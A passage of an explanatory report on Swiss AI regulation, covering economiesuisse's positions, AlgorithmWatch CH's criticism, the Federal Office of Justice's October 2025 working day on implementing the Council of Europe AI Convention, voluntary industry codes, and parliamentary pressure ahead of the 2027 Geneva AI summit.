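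economiesuisse does offer a reason why regulation might reduce the use of AI: it said in 2023 that hasty rules would place a massive burden on small and medium-sized companies. This is plausible for companies that build or use high-risk systems. But the European Commission estimated that such systems make up only 5% to 15% of AI applications, as the Office fédéral de la justice reports, and the great majority of systems carry minimal risk. The estimate dates from 2021, before the EU added rules for general-purpose models.

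Some rules might even encourage companies and the public to use AI. economiesuisse itself considers public trust essential. Herzog told Swissinfo that a framework based on principles provides legal clarity and can attract investors.

Existing law can also hold back innovation. A survey for the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs suggested that data protection rules, or uncertainty about how they apply, were preventing useful applications of AI. Developers often train AI on large amounts of personal data from many sources, which fits poorly with the principle of collecting no more data than necessary. Whether this is legal can depend on the individual case. Clearer rules may therefore sometimes be better for growth than leaving the law as it is.

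### AlgorithmWatch CH's criticism

AlgorithmWatch CH, a Zurich group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms and AI, thinks the government's plan does too little. In February 2025 it told Swissinfo that the plan was a step in the right direction but "timid and not very far-sighted". It wanted faster and more decisive action to protect people's rights, make AI more sustainable and limit the dominance of a few large companies.

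Its director, Angela Müller, went into more detail in a June 2026 interview with Heimann, *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*. She said the state should set conditions that AI companies must meet before their products reach the market, and conditions for those who use AI. She also called for publicly funded AI and more support for journalism. She is concerned that companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta combine economic power with influence over politics and public opinion.

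economiesuisse's four arguments do not answer this concern. Existing law might cover every individual decision an AI system makes and still leave a few companies with too much power. But the Convention is not mainly about market power either, so even its more extensive implementation would probably satisfy only part of AlgorithmWatch CH's demands.

The interview's headline quotes Müller as blaming "intensive lobbying" for Switzerland's slow progress on regulation, but neither the headline nor AlgorithmWatch CH's statement to Swissinfo identifies economiesuisse as responsible. economiesuisse published its growth study with Google, one of the companies Müller criticises. This shows that the two worked together to promote AI's economic benefits, but not that either delayed the bill. economiesuisse's public position also gives only limited support to the accusation, because it called concrete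 rules premature in 2023 but a year later backed a white paper that warned against leaving the law unchanged.

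## Has economiesuisse responded to a draft law?

No, because the government has not published one. BAKOM announced on 28 October 2026 that the consultation would take place in spring 2027, and that still appears to be the plan as of early December. economiesuisse sent a representative to a government workshop on the bill in October 2025, but it does not seem to have commented publicly on the workshop or later preparations.

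The timetable has slipped a few months from the original target of late 2026. In November 2025 the Federal Office of Justice, which leads the drafting, still expected the consultation to open in late 2026 or early 2027. BAKOM gives no reason for the later date. Before the consultation can open, other federal offices must comment on the draft internally and the Federal Council must approve it.

The bill will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. In 2023 economiesuisse thought the law on discrimination and data protection needed no changes for now. So it may well object to parts of the bill, even though it welcomed the government's general approach.

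### The working day of October 2025

On 27 October 2025 the Federal Office of Justice brought together about 60 people to discuss how Switzerland should implement the Convention. They came from politics, public administration, business, research and civil society. Google, Microsoft, the bank UBS, the trade union Syndicom and a consumer federation sent representatives. Angela Müller attended for AlgorithmWatch CH.

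Angela Anthamatten, who co-wrote economiesuisse's article of 12 February 2025, represented the federation. The Federal Office of Justice's attendance list seems to place her in the groups on non-discrimination and transparency.

There were nine groups, and the office gave each a question to answer. These five matter most for companies:

- What form should an impact assessment for AI systems take?
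- Should the law ban some uses of AI or impose a moratorium on them?
- What must Swiss law add to combat discrimination by algorithms?
- Which authority should supervise the use of AI, and with what powers?
- What role should technical standards and codes of conduct play?

The other groups discussed democracy, automated decisions, transparency, and innovation and research.

The Bundesamt für Justiz had to decide how much to add to the existing impact assessment duty, which the state enforces only weakly. In its briefing papers, the office explained that a company faces no direct penalty for failing to carry out the assessment required by the Data Protection Act. The federal data protection commissioner can order one and threaten a fine of up to CHF 250,000, but only after learning of the case. The office wanted the new assessment to be precise enough to prevent harm, but not so cumbersome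 that it discouraged people from using it. It also did not want companies to do the same work twice.

A ban would change more for companies than for public authorities. The constitution already forbids authorities to restrict fundamental rights without a legal basis, with or without AI. The office therefore thought a ban on particular uses by the state would be largely symbolic unless Parliament wrote it into the constitution. That constitutional rule does not apply to companies, so Parliament would have to prohibit a practice explicitly. The office gave emotion recognition and social scoring as examples of practices Parliament might consider banning.

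The office also asked all the groups which rules should apply to both the state and companies, and whether developers of AI systems should have duties as well as the organisations that use them. The Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Comment mettre en œuvre la convention du Conseil de l’Europe sur l’IA* (2025), the official report on the day, records several disagreements:

| Question | One view | Another view |
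|---|---|---|
| Should the state and companies follow the same basic rules? | Yes, for legal certainty and equal treatment | The law should leave room for different solutions in each canton or sector |
| Should developers have duties too? | Yes, because they shape the systems, and small companies that use them often cannot analyse the risks in depth | The main responsibility should lie with the organisation that uses the system, because it decides on the purpose |
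| Should the law ban some uses? | Yes, in selected cases, according to members of the democracy group | Several other groups were very reluctant |
| Should Switzerland follow the EU? | Yes, EU rules should be the guide | Switzerland should rely on its own principles rather than detailed rules |

Participants also broadly agreed that public bodies and companies should both be transparent and accountable, and that people should know when they are talking to a chatbot. Most favoured moderate regulation that builds on existing law.

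The report rarely identifies who held which view, so it is hard to say how far business and civil society differed. It attributes to a business perspective the view that supervision should remain the state's responsibility and not pass to private actors. Participants from public administration and research wanted developers to assess risks systematically, disclose them and give researchers access to relevant data. Someone in the democracy group suggested an independent "Swissmedic for AI", modelled on the Swiss agency that authorises medicines. It is unclear from the report whether that idea came from a campaign group, an official or a company.

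Several groups opposed a special AI law and preferred selective additions to the existing laws on data protection, product safety and product liability. Many participants also rejected a "Swiss finish", meaning Swiss rules that go further than the EU's. Both views are close to economiesuisse's published position, but the report does not attribute them to the federation. Other business groups or people from outside business may have argued for them at the workshop. The office cautioned that the results were not representative.

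In the same report, the office answered common questions about its plans, saying that rules for companies should be more flexible than those for public bodies, which is good news for economiesuisse. The choice between a separate AI law and amendments to existing laws was still open. The office considered the content more important than the form, though economiesuisse might care about the form more than the office does.

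The office did not plan another working day. It planned to discuss the results with a group of experts from inside and outside the federal administration, and described the consultation as the main opportunity for organisations to make concrete proposals.

### Voluntary commitments and the October 2026 documents

The government is also preparing non-binding measures. On 10 February 2026 its Digital Switzerland Advisory Board discussed codes of ethics, standards and voluntary commitments by individual industries. Albert Rösti, the communications minister, chaired the meeting, where the board considered ideas for self-regulation from the media and energy industries.

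According to the Swiss Federal Council's press release *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), the participants broadly welcomed the combination of a legal framework and non-binding measures, partly because a law usually takes several years, whereas an industry can adopt a code much sooner. Rösti said that everyone involved should have room to innovate, but that this must not compromise fundamental rights. The board's membership changes from meeting to meeting, and the press release does not name the business representatives, so it is unclear whether economiesuisse was among them.

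BAKOM published the first results of this work on 28 October 2026. One is a report, based on a survey of all federal agencies, on current and planned AI measures in sectors such as transport, energy, health and the media. The other is a guide for associations and companies that want to write their own AI code of conduct. It offers blocks of text at three levels of detail and suggests a process for agreeing on a commitment.

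Both documents fit what economiesuisse has asked for, though the guide fits better. It helps associations, including many of economiesuisse's own members, draft the industry agreements that the federation wants alongside legislation. Because the guide is only a toolkit, its effect will depend on how many associations adopt a code, how demanding they make it and whether anyone checks that companies comply.

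The sectoral report takes the field-by-field approach to AI that economiesuisse prefers. However, economiesuisse also wants lawmakers to act only where they find a concrete gap, and a list of planned measures does not show that each one is necessary. economiesuisse could therefore support the sectoral approach and still oppose some of the measures.

Neither document removes the need for a bill, because self-regulation alone would probably not satisfy the Convention. The government also still has to produce a plan, due by the end of 2026, for carrying out the non-binding measures.

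At the working day, the Federal Office of Justice distinguished self-regulation, in which private actors write their own rules, from co-regulation, in which the state takes an active part. Under co-regulation, a law could make a private technical standard binding by referring to it, or an authority could approve a code that an industry had written. economiesuisse has asked for industry agreements and self-declared compliance, which seem closer to self-regulation. It has not made clear whether it would also accept co-regulation, which could give supervisors more to enforce.

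### What economiesuisse has said about other bills

economiesuisse has formally commented on at least one other bill that raised questions about AI. In May 2023 the government opened a consultation on changing copyright law so that large online services would have to pay media companies for showing short extracts and link previews of their articles. IGE, the federal intellectual property institute, noted in its letter to the cantons that AI-generated answers could already replace such extracts. The bill might therefore also have to cover payment for the use of journalism by AI applications.

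economiesuisse replied on 13 September 2023. In economiesuisse's *Stellungnahme zur Änderung des Urheberrechtsgesetzes* (2023), Herzog and Ritscher took no position for or against the payment itself. The federation's members disagreed. Some thought that it would strengthen the media, while others feared that platforms would show less news and that people would find it harder to get information online. The available studies also contradicted each other on whether the change was necessary.

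By contrast, economiesuisse clearly opposed adding AI to an already complicated bill. It argued that dealing with AI in isolation would set a "dangerous precedent", because the debate had only just begun and required a broad look at existing legislation beyond copyright.

Both chambers of Parliament have since taken the opposite position and sent the bill back to the Federal Council so that it would take account of AI, as Netzwoche's *Parlament will KI-Anbieter in die Pflicht nehmen* (2025) reports. The government must now examine how AI affects search engines, platforms and payment for journalism.

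In its submission, economiesuisse opposed adding AI to a copyright bill, even though it generally prefers targeted changes to existing laws over a general AI law. It objected partly because lawmakers had not yet reviewed the law as a whole. That objection would be much weaker against the bill due in 2027, because the government has now carried out such a review and intends to deal with several subjects together.

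economiesuisse's more recent *Platform regulation* (19 February 2026) concerns a bill on communication platforms and search engines, which is not an AI bill but raises similar questions about supervision. The federation supported the aim of enforcing existing law better online, but wanted the bill to contain only minimum standards for procedures. It considered BAKOM's proposed powers, the threatened fines and the possible blocking of websites excessive.

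economiesuisse also demanded that Switzerland recognise equivalent procedures, evidence and reports that platforms already produce under foreign rules. This is more concrete than its general call for compatible AI rules. Applied to AI, the same idea might allow a company that had assessed a system under the EU AI Act to use that assessment in Switzerland instead of writing a second one. economiesuisse has not proposed this for the Convention, and the assessment would still have to cover what the Convention requires. But it would be a way to reduce costs for exporters.

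### Political pressure before the consultation

The government is preparing the bill while Switzerland takes a more prominent role in international AI talks. Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out its objectives for the event.

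On 6 July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, Rösti said that governance must put people at the centre, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Two days later he called international governance positive if it is "minimal", as Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reports. His view of international governance resembles economiesuisse's preference for restraint, but he was not talking about the Swiss bill, which the justice department is drafting.

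Some members of Parliament want the government to be more ambitious. According to *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026), members of the National Council, the larger chamber, from all parliamentary groups called for the summit to focus on global risks from AI. Linda De Ventura, a Social Democrat, submitted a motion with 14 co-signatories during the autumn session. It would instruct the Federal Council to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement, as ambitious as possible, to control severe risks from particularly capable AI.

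The Federal Council opposes the motion, although it partly shares the concern behind it, as Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November. Parliament can still adopt the motion, but that would not directly change the bill, because the motion concerns a new treaty and the bill carries out an existing one. The motion's supporters could, however, use the consultation to ask for stricter rules on powerful systems.

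In October 2026, 30 members from both chambers of parliament formed a parliamentary group on AI, chaired by Dominik Blunschy, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026). Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council who attended the working day, called for innovation through trust. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, Andrey (2026) argued that the Geneva AI summit must do more than end with a group photograph. Swiss consultations normally last at least three months, so the one on the draft law could still be open when the summit begins.
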